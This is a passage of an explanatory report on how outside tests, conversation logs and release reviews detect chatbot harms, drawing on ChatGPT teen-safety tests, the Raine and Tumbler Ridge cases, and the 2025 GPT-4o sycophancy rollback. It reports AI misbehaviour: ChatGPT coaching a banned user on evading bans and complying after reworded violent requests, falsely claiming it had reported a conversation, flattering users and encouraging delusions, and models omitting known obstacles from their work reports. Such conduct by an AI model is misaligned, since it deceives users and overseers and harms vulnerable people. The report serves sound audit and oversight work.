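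The three-hour delay cannot explain all of these results, however. Over several weeks before the launch, testers used one linked account to send 541 prompts that the psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. Only two alerts followed, one of them three days after the first such message. OpenAI may apply a stricter standard for alerting a parent than the psychiatrists did for offering a hotline, and its employees review each flagged conversation before notifying the parent. The objection does not affect the crisis referral results, because those referrals do not depend on a linked account. OpenAI also added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked accounts during a crisis would have had no way of knowing that alerts were not yet working.

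The institute receives part of its funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation (Los Angeles Times, *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*). OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a Californian statute on chatbots and children named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. The funding could bias the institute towards OpenAI, and the campaigning could bias it against the company. The psychiatrists classified the prompts in advance, which limits both biases, but the institute did not measure how closely its testers agreed when scoring the answers.

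### What the tests say about real use

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, published a test of the same product as *Safety Not Found*. According to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un "adolescente"*, the group opened four accounts in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, gave each a 13-year-old's date of birth and linked each to a parent account. The group counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or illegal drug use, or if it presented these things as positive or normal. By this definition, 41% of the answers were harmful. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers included attempts to get around the safeguards, such as saying the request was for homework. The parent accounts did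 not reliably receive alerts in this test either.

Common Sense Media, by contrast, reported that in its tests ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used different prompts and criteria, and counted an answer as harmful even when it came with a warning or a crisis panel. A reply that listed drugs that cause vomiting and then gave a hotline number would therefore fail the Center's test but count as a success in Common Sense Media's figures for crisis referrals.

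The 82% figure may partly reflect repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 41% chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester who tried three times would get at least one 79% of the time, without any clever wording. Teenagers can also try three times, so the higher figure matters, but it does not mean that four in five ordinary answers are harmful.

OpenAI's reply was that the method does not reflect common real-world use. As a statement about prevalence, this is correct. The share of all conversations in which the harm occurs is:

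(share of conversations in which the situation arises) × (share of those in which the system fails)

A test with simulated users estimates how often a system fails in a given kind of conversation, but not how common that kind of conversation is. Suppose ChatGPT offers no resource in 26% of the conversations that call for one. If one in every 1,000 conversations calls for a resource, the failure occurs 26 times in 100,000 conversations. If one in every 10,000 does, it occurs between two and three times. The test results would be the same in both cases, and only the company has the records to show which is true.

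Even the second number is approximate, because the test did not try to match how often teenagers mention each condition. Common Sense Media says in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that its prompts emulate the topics and questions young people raise, but the testers spread them over more than a dozen clinical conditions. If teenagers write about depression more often than mania, the average failure rate they encounter will differ from the test average.

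A low prevalence would not be much of a defence, though, because a crisis referral exists for an uncommon situation, and a parent wants to know whether it will work when that situation arises. Testing with simulated users is a better way to find out than randomly sampling real conversations, because the sample might contain hardly any crises.

These tests are also hard to compare over time unless the method stays the same. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers sent each of 60 prompts to ChatGPT's underlying model 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful. They used the interface for software developers, whereas the 2026 test used teenage accounts on the consumer product. The fall from 53% to 41% is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT became safer. The 1,200 answers also came from only 60 prompts, so they are not independent of each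 other.

In *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the group said that the earlier failures were "not a random bug" and attributed them to OpenAI deliberately designing features to create an emotional connection. Harmful answers in half of the attempts point to default behaviour rather than an occasional error, but they are not evidence of intent.

### New York's compulsory bias audit

New York City requires a kind of output-level audit. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per instance, according to Cen and Alur.

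The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool screens 400 men and passes 200 of them, and screens 300 women and passes 120. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women.

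Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might breach other laws against discrimination.

A good ratio can also hide a problem, because the city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women at one company, and 30% of men and 50% of women at another, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The combined selection rate is 40% for both men and women, so the ratio is 1.0, even though it is 0.6 at each company.

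The larger gap for harm caused by early design choices is that the auditor does not have to ask what the tool predicts or why its developer chose that target. A tool that selects people who resemble current staff might reject anyone with a long career break. If this affected men and women about equally, the ratio would stay close to 1.0, as it would for a tool that picked applicants at random. The law also requires no figures for age or disability. The New York auditor can therefore calculate the required figures correctly and still miss the harm, as the actuaries did when they judged the health-care algorithm by how well it predicted cost.

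For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the law required one.

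In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) later reviewed how the city had applied the law. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it checked. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

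Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of harm because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved and cannot compare their result with those of thousands of others.

### Why some audits led to change

All three companies named in *Gender Shades* released better versions of their products, though the paper had no legal force, while Local Law 144 is backed by fines and has produced few published audits. One reason for the difference is that Buolamwini and Gebru looked for failures hidden by the average and showed each company which group its product was failing. An employer that learns its impact ratio is 0.7 still doesn't know what to change, and may not be able to change the tool if another company built it.

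*Gender Shades* also compared competitors in one table. New York's summaries are on separate employers' websites, so applicants and journalists cannot easily rank them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN also compared competitors in an investigation published in March 2026, testing ten chatbots from accounts for 13-year-olds. Eight helped to plan violent attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Such comparisons make it harder for the worst performers to call the behaviour unavoidable. Private complaints seem to achieve less. The Center sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content and received one response, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

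The retest let outsiders use the same photographs to check the companies' claims of improvement, and it showed that IBM had fixed only part of the problem. Common Sense Media can likewise rerun its prompts after OpenAI's next update.

The companies in *Gender Shades* also had a commercial reason to act, since software that classifies more faces correctly is a better product. By contrast, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred sycophantic answers, so a company that removes such behaviour from its chatbot may lose users. Publicity alone is less likely to work on chatbot companies, and enforcement matters more.

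Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to earn users' trust, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Oregon followed in November, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate says its *Fake friend* research is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. ChatGPT failed the institute's tests on all three in 2026.

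## What prompts and conversation logs reveal

A company's own staff can look up how often a failure occurs in real use and which instructions are behind it, because they have the stored conversations and the system prompt. Outside testers have to guess at both. Whether staff find a harm caused by a default depends largely on what they look for. In many log reviews, the reviewer decides whether a user is dangerous or in danger, and can do so correctly without ever judging the model's replies.

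### What a system prompt shows

A system prompt is written in ordinary sentences, so a reviewer can read it without technical training. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) write in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that the prompt shows what the developer intended and some of the design choices behind the product. They add that if the company keeps old versions, the reviewer can see who changed an instruction, when and why, and whether the company's practice matches its public promises.

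Reviewing prompts and conversation logs works well when the prompt is the cause of the harmful behaviour. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made false claims about a "white genocide". xAI found that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and reversed the change. A reviewer could have found the new text quickly by comparing the prompt with its previous version, and a record of approvals would have shown that nobody had approved the change.

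OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's system prompt after users complained about its sycophancy. According to Neumann and colleagues, both Grok and GPT-4o needed further adjustments. For GPT-4o this is unsurprising, since a reviewer could not have learned about the reward signal from users' ratings by reading the prompt.

The prompt is weak evidence of behaviour for other reasons too. The same instruction can affect different models differently. Even in one model, its effect can depend on the phrasing, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards in place. The product's software may also add stored memories or search results to the model's input that are not in a copy of the system prompt.

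The hypothetical shopping assistant whose developer rewarded revenue in training might have a system prompt that reads "Recommend the product that best meets the customer's needs". Most reviewers would approve of that instruction. To measure its effect, they would have to send the assistant the same few hundred questions with and without it. If the assistant recommends the more expensive machine 70% of the time without the instruction and 68% with it, the instruction has little effect and the preference comes from somewhere else.

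Vague instructions also make audits harder. Recent American regulation calls for models to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Neumann and colleagues ask whether a truth-seeking model has to give sources, state its uncertainty, reject false premises or present contested evidence. Two companies could use the same wording to mean different things and get different behaviour, and a regulator who checked only the wording would pass both.

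Neumann and colleagues warn that auditors who inspect prompts can end up certifying what a developer intended instead of how the system performs. They add that a developer could write a prompt to satisfy the regulator while steering the model through fine-tuning or hidden code, although they give no example of a company doing so. They want companies to document each version of a prompt, the reasons for each change and who approved it, and to retest the model's behaviour after every update. This would help most with failures like Grok's. If a default comes from training, even a complete prompt history might show nothing wrong.

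### From classifier score to action

Conversation logs record what the model did, and companies use them in two ways. In *case triage*, they pick out individual conversations that may need a response, such as a ban or a call to the police. In *pattern analysis*, they group many conversations to find out what the system does in general.

Triage usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each message is to involve, say, self-harm or violence. The company sets a threshold, and conversations that score above it enter a queue. A human reviewer reads each one and closes the case, bans the user or passes the case to senior staff, who may contact the authorities.

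When a classifier flags conversations for human review, its threshold and the number of reviewers determine how well the process works. Suppose a product has 10 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them involve serious danger. The classifier flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and, by mistake, 0.1% of the others. Reviewers receive about 10,900 conversations a day, of which 900 are dangerous. At five minutes each, the company needs about 114 people working eight-hour days to read them all.

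If the company employs only 100 reviewers, the backlog grows by about 1,300 conversations a day. After a month, a newly flagged conversation waits around four days, which is too long if somebody is in immediate danger. The company can raise the threshold to shorten the queue, but the classifier will then miss more of the dangerous conversations. It could also let software close the simplest cases, but that software is another classifier with the same trade-off.

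Even with no backlog, triage only finds people at risk. Reviewers assess the user, such as whether a threat is credible, and can do this perfectly while the model keeps giving the same answers to everyone else.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes his chat log in unusual detail, but it presents only one side of the lawsuit. OpenAI denies responsibility for suicides and violence by its users, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026).

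The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If OpenAI had sent every message above 90% to a human reviewer, Adam's conversations would have entered the review queue up to 23 times, or up to 181 times with a 50% threshold. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. His parents say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company had the means to do so and used it to block requests for copyrighted text.

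A photograph of his preparations that Adam uploaded a few hours before his death scored 0% for self-harm risk. This is a known weakness of scoring each item separately, because an object that looks harmless in one picture can be alarming after months of messages about suicide. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations and seen the escalation. They present the scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time, but it is for the court to decide whether that is accurate.

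According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. A reviewer could have judged whether Adam was at risk from his messages alone, but one examining ChatGPT's default behaviour would have started with ChatGPT's count. That count could include offers of help as well as harmful replies.

The Raines trace ChatGPT's replies to changes in OpenAI's behaviour specification:

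| Date | How ChatGPT was to handle suicide and self-harm, according to the Raines |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse outright |
| 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o | Give users space to feel heard, and do not change the subject or end the conversation; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm is no longer in the "disallowed content" category |

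They argue that the 2024 rules contradicted each other, because the model had to continue conversations about self-harm without encouraging self-harm. They add that, under the specification, ChatGPT had to assume good intentions and could not ask users what they meant, so it could not find out whether a request was really about suicide. In their view, OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product.

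If the Raines are right, this was a default-set harm, and no decision about Adam's account could have corrected it for other users. But the complaint does not prove their claim. It can be reasonable to let people talk about suicide, because someone who receives a flat refusal may not ask anyone else for help. The wording could reflect that concern, a wish to increase use, or both. Emails and drafts from the time would be better evidence of the motive than the final text.

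The timing also does not prove that a new rule caused the change in Adam's use. The Raines say that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. His condition may have been getting worse anyway, and one person's log is not enough to separate that from the rule's effect. A change to the document may also not affect the model on the same day.

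OpenAI has explained such failures differently. On the day the Raines first sued, it published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. In that explanation the model departed from its rules, whereas the Raines mainly argue that it followed them. Training on longer conversations would address departures from the rules, but if the rules are at fault, someone has to rewrite them. Both explanations could be partly true, and the Raines use the post as evidence against OpenAI.

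The case is one of a growing number. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, including 30 new ones about a school shooting in Canada. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's governor signed Adam's Law that month and that OpenAI had endorsed it.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company says that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, about 99% of its newer models' responses followed its safety policies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement if the policies are sound, but a model that followed a harmful policy just as often would get the same score.

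### The Tumbler Ridge decision

OpenAI's handling of the Canadian case is the best-documented example of triage that reached human reviewers. In June 2025 its automated monitoring flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to inform Canadian authorities.

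OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to refer the case to the police because the company concluded that it did not meet the threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Such visits are a real concern because many people write about violence without intending any. It is also unclear whether a report from OpenAI would have prompted the local police to act again. They already knew Van Rootselaar, had visited her home over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it.

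Critics think the wrong people made the decision. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that the police should judge whether a threat is credible, and suggested that AI companies file reports of suspicious activity as banks do. SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026) relays his comments and those of Ryan Calo, a law professor, who pointed out that therapists have a duty to warn when they know someone will get hurt.

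The two sides disagree about where to set the threshold and who should apply it, but both treat the conversation as evidence about the user. Events after the ban show why it was also evidence about the model.

Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar soon opened a second account and used it for eight months to discuss weapons and attacks. She told ChatGPT about the ban, and it advised her on how to avoid another. ChatGPT sometimes refused a violent request but complied after she repeated or reworded it. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after the killer's name became public.

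The ban applied to only one account, so other users could still get ChatGPT to comply by rewording a request. In April 2026, two months after the shooting, the Mother Jones reporter posed as someone planning a similar attack and also got around ChatGPT's occasional refusals. Two sets of conversations cannot establish how often this happens, and OpenAI may have changed the model between them, but they suggest that the behaviour did not depend on one unusual user.

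Mother Jones based its account on parts of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT history and on three sources with knowledge of the matter. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. It denies the allegations in lawsuits from victims and their families, and says it introduced stronger protocols after the shooting.

The threshold OpenAI has described depends on the user's plans, not the model's replies. A reviewer could therefore apply it correctly, ban the right person and close the case without asking whether ChatGPT would give the next person the same answers. Adding that question to the case form would take little effort, but the company might not welcome the results. Marple told the New York Times that reporting such cases forces companies to share information about how their product may be making threats worse.

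### Reading one log for the model's behaviour

Someone who reads conversation logs for the model's behaviour can find problems that a classifier for risky users would miss. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied all of the conversations between ChatGPT and a user named Brooks, whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT kept assuring Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI to the way their exchange was feeding his delusions and distress, but this was untrue.

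In the log, the false claim looks like a working safeguard. To test it, Adler had to check outside the conversation whether ChatGPT had really sent such a report. Users can't easily check this, and someone in distress might stop looking for help because they believe OpenAI already knows. A triage reviewer could have correctly classified Brooks as a user at risk and still overlooked the claim.

Repeated false claims in one log are a reason to check other logs, but something specific to very long conversations could have caused them. To find out whether the behaviour is a default, someone has to examine many users' conversations, and a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot have people read them all.

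### Grouping conversations without reading them

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a way to do this in *Clio* (2024). Clio is a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations and report what large numbers of them have in common. Its makers compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy, describes the main steps:

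1. A language model reads each conversation and writes down one aspect of it, called a facet, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. A message from a nurse in Leeds who wants to skip her sister's wedding might become "user wants help declining a family invitation".
2. Software groups facets with similar meanings into clusters, so this one might join thousands of others about awkward family messages.
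3. The system removes clusters that contain few conversations or few users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
4. A language model checks the summary of each remaining cluster and grades it for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary that names a person or place gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.

The original system then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad subject and move to narrower ones. The analyst can tell from the summaries which kinds of conversation are common, without reading the conversations themselves.

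In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving approach to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs of "disempowerment potential", which roughly means that the assistant might weaken a person's own judgement or control over their life. Triage rarely covers this kind of harm. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or that they had a grand, special identity. In others, it passed definitive moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's description, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

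Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole dataset, so someone who read 1,000 conversations at random could easily have seen none. But on a product with 10 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 severe cases a day. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle, so the overall average understates the risk for people who use the assistant that way.

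Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential, much as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic answers. A company that read only the conversations its users disliked would tend to miss the problem, and one that trained its model on the ratings could make it worse.

Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common over time. A new model may have been more inclined to agree with people, or users may have started to bring it more personal problems. Only the first explanation points to a change in the model's defaults. An analyst could tell these explanations apart by comparing conversations on the same subject before and after a model update, or by sending old messages to the new model.

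### Choosing what to count

The results of pattern analysis depend on what the analyst asks about each conversation. If the facet is what the user asked for, the hypothetical shopping assistant's conversations form a large cluster called "advice on buying a vacuum cleaner", which looks harmless. To find the problem, the analyst would have to ask how the price of the recommended machine compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. Clio can extract several facets from each conversation, but the analyst still has to think of the right one.

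Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a post of 27 October 2025 in which OpenAI estimated how often conversations with ChatGPT reflect psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. Estimates like these help a company decide how many clinicians to consult and how much crisis support to build. But they describe the users' condition, and would be the same whether ChatGPT was calming these people or making them worse. To judge the model, OpenAI would also have to measure how the model responded and compare that with an outside standard, such as what clinicians would have written.

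The Raines' claim about the 2025 specification would suit such an analysis. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs could take conversations about self-harm from the weeks before and after 12 February, match them by what users wrote, and compare ChatGPT's replies. If harmful replies became more common across thousands of users, the explanation that Adam's condition was simply getting worse would become much less plausible. The analyst would still have to rule out other product changes in those weeks.

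The privacy rules can hide rare harms. Suppose a harmful reply occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the analyst examines a million. There will be about 10 examples, and the system will discard them if the minimum cluster size is 50. The analyst would need at least 5 million conversations to expect 50 examples, and the software would still have to put them all in the same cluster. Most harms caused by defaults are common enough to reach the minimum cluster size, but harms from a default that applies only in a rare emergency may not be.

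The summaries can also be unreliable, because the language model that writes them can miss the same problems as the assistant, as automated graders do. It may call a reply "supportive" when the reply encouraged a delusion. People should therefore check a sample of summaries against the original conversations, but this brings back the privacy problem that the method was meant to avoid.

### Privacy

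Clio's privacy protections depend on a language model following an instruction to remove identifying details, and on a further language-model check for any that remain. This lowers the risk of exposing someone but does not mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights* studies the remaining risk from an attacker's side.

Human reviewers expose users more directly. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for this, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Each contractor reads an excerpt, summarises what the user wanted and rates several possible replies from one to seven. A filter first removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, but OpenAI acknowledges that the filter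 can miss unusual identifying details. The contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes a location.

In several conversations, users asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential. The setting that makes conversations available for this work is on by default for consumer accounts, so many people have probably never decided whether to take part. OpenAI has pointed to a page on its website that says people may review content to improve its models.

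Project Lily is better suited than triage to finding harm caused by a model's defaults, because its contractors judge the model's replies. Their instructions include making ChatGPT less sycophantic, but OpenAI chose that target after GPT-4o had attracted widespread criticism. The contractors apply the criteria they receive, which are unlikely to cover a harm that nobody at the company has recognised yet.

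Analysts can study some harmful behaviour without identifying users. To find out how often ChatGPT falsely claims to have reported a conversation, for example, they could search for the claim automatically and would not need anyone's name or location. Privacy conflicts more sharply with oversight when the harm depends on a person's circumstances, because the details that would identify Brooks or Adam Raine also explain why particular replies were dangerous.

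### What happened after the conversation

Conversation logs don't record what happens after the user stops typing. Sharma and colleagues found that people appeared to use the messages Claude had written, but the logs usually didn't show whether a message ended a friendship or saved one, so they measured the potential for disempowerment. Chatbot companies rarely have anything like the health records that exposed the flaw in the American health-care algorithm.

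They tend to learn about outcomes when something terrible becomes public. According to SFist, an OpenAI employee checked whether the man who blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had used ChatGPT, but only after the attack. The Raines found their son's conversations when they searched his devices. Digital Trends reports that The Wall Street Journal has linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but notes that these associations do not prove the chatbot caused the events.

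Cases that reach the news over-represent deaths and violence, and leave out people who gave up a job or stopped speaking to their family on a chatbot's advice. They also leave out people whom a conversation helped, so researchers cannot use them to judge whether the average effect is good or bad. Companies could ask a random group of users for permission to contact them again after a month, although people in the greatest difficulty would probably be the least likely to reply.

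Better evidence does not always lead to a change in the product. OpenAI and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied heavy users of ChatGPT and published troubling results in March 2025. Safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage users to take a break during very long sessions. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been severely affected.

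## Tests and approval before release

Outside tests and log reviews usually begin once a product has users. Release review can stop a harmful default behaviour before then, and reviewers can ask the training team what has changed. In April 2025 OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on an update to GPT-4o, launched it, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company then published a detailed account of what the checks had found.

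### What went into the GPT-4o update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. To make an update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data.

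OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 5 and 8. If user ratings make up 30% of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, at 7.1 to 6.6. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.0 to 6.5. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although both signals still score the replies as before.

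OpenAI called this an early assessment. It was more cautious about memory, which worsened sycophancy in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it expanded its tests.

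OpenAI evaluated both the individual changes and the combined model. Testing each change separately could not have exposed a fault that came from the combination, so it matters more what the evaluations of the combined model measured.

### What each check found

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared test sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
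| Expert testing | Long hands-on sessions with staff who know the behaviour specification well | Some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |

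OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block releases.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time, researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and the behaviour specification already told the model not to flatter people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists and advisers at American government agencies, notes that public datasets for measuring sycophancy were available, so a basic test would have taken fairly little work. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* agrees that OpenAI should have had a test, but adds that it is unclear what one would have shown. OpenAI would also have needed to decide in advance which score was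 bad enough to stop a launch.

An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the two groups' average results. OpenAI's test was weak partly because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A good result showed that training had raised approval, which could have happened because the answers were more useful or more flattering.

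A larger test would not have shown why people approved. Suppose 50,000 people try each version and rate one answer each, and approval rises from 70% to 72%. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but flattery is a plausible reason for it, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic model. To check for flattery, OpenAI could have scored the same answers on something it had not used in training, such as how often the model agreed with a false claim.

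Another problem was that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, as it admitted in its first statement, which Georgetown Law quotes. A user can give an answer a thumbs-up and later regret following it.

The remaining check was the expert testers, some of whom were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. They had only an impression, while test scores were good and users were satisfied. OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether that impression was enough reason to hold back the update. They launched it, and the company later said this was the wrong call.

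The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Lambert estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release like this one, and notes that models often seem slightly odd in ways that are hard to pin down. A company that stopped every launch that made a tester uneasy would release very little. But before choosing whether to launch or cancel, OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few hundred similar prompts, and compared the old and new models' answers.

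Some of Lambert's colleagues in the field believe OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only when people complained. Lambert thinks it was an ordinary error in training and evaluation. OpenAI's account supports him, though the company has a reason to prefer that explanation. Georgetown Law wanted to see internal messages and the approval record, which would be better evidence.

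### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users took two days to find that ChatGPT had become too flattering, which the release review had missed, partly because the fault was so obvious in use. According to Georgetown Law, users reported that ChatGPT had praised a deliberately ridiculous business idea and supported someone's decision to stop taking their medication. If the model had become only slightly more flattering, it might have stayed in place for months.

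On 2 May OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, would be able to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- Release review would include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some models would have an "alpha" phase in which volunteers tried them first.
- OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better measure whether models followed the behaviour specification.
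- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law could not tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises, because the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent verification. Nobody outside OpenAI knew who had approved the April update or what score it had needed for approval.

There is now more evidence, and it is strongest for the first promise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, describes an evaluation of alignment (whether a model does what its developer and users intend) that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI has also disclosed unflattering results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, or safety report, for two models released in November. According to the card, both were less resistant at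 first to attempts to bypass their safeguards and were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

The evidence on sycophancy tests is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception, mental health and false statements that users had flagged. Its chapters on safety, health and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it under another name or without publishing the results. Outsiders have almost no way to judge whether testers' impressions now carry more weight. OpenAI promised the alpha phase only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise.

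In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes using language models to search old conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. The company uses mood only as a clue and does not train the model to improve it, which avoids the mistake of April 2025. However, this kind of search would be a poor way to find flattery, because flattery tends to put people in a better mood.

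### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company had designed the model to carry out complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

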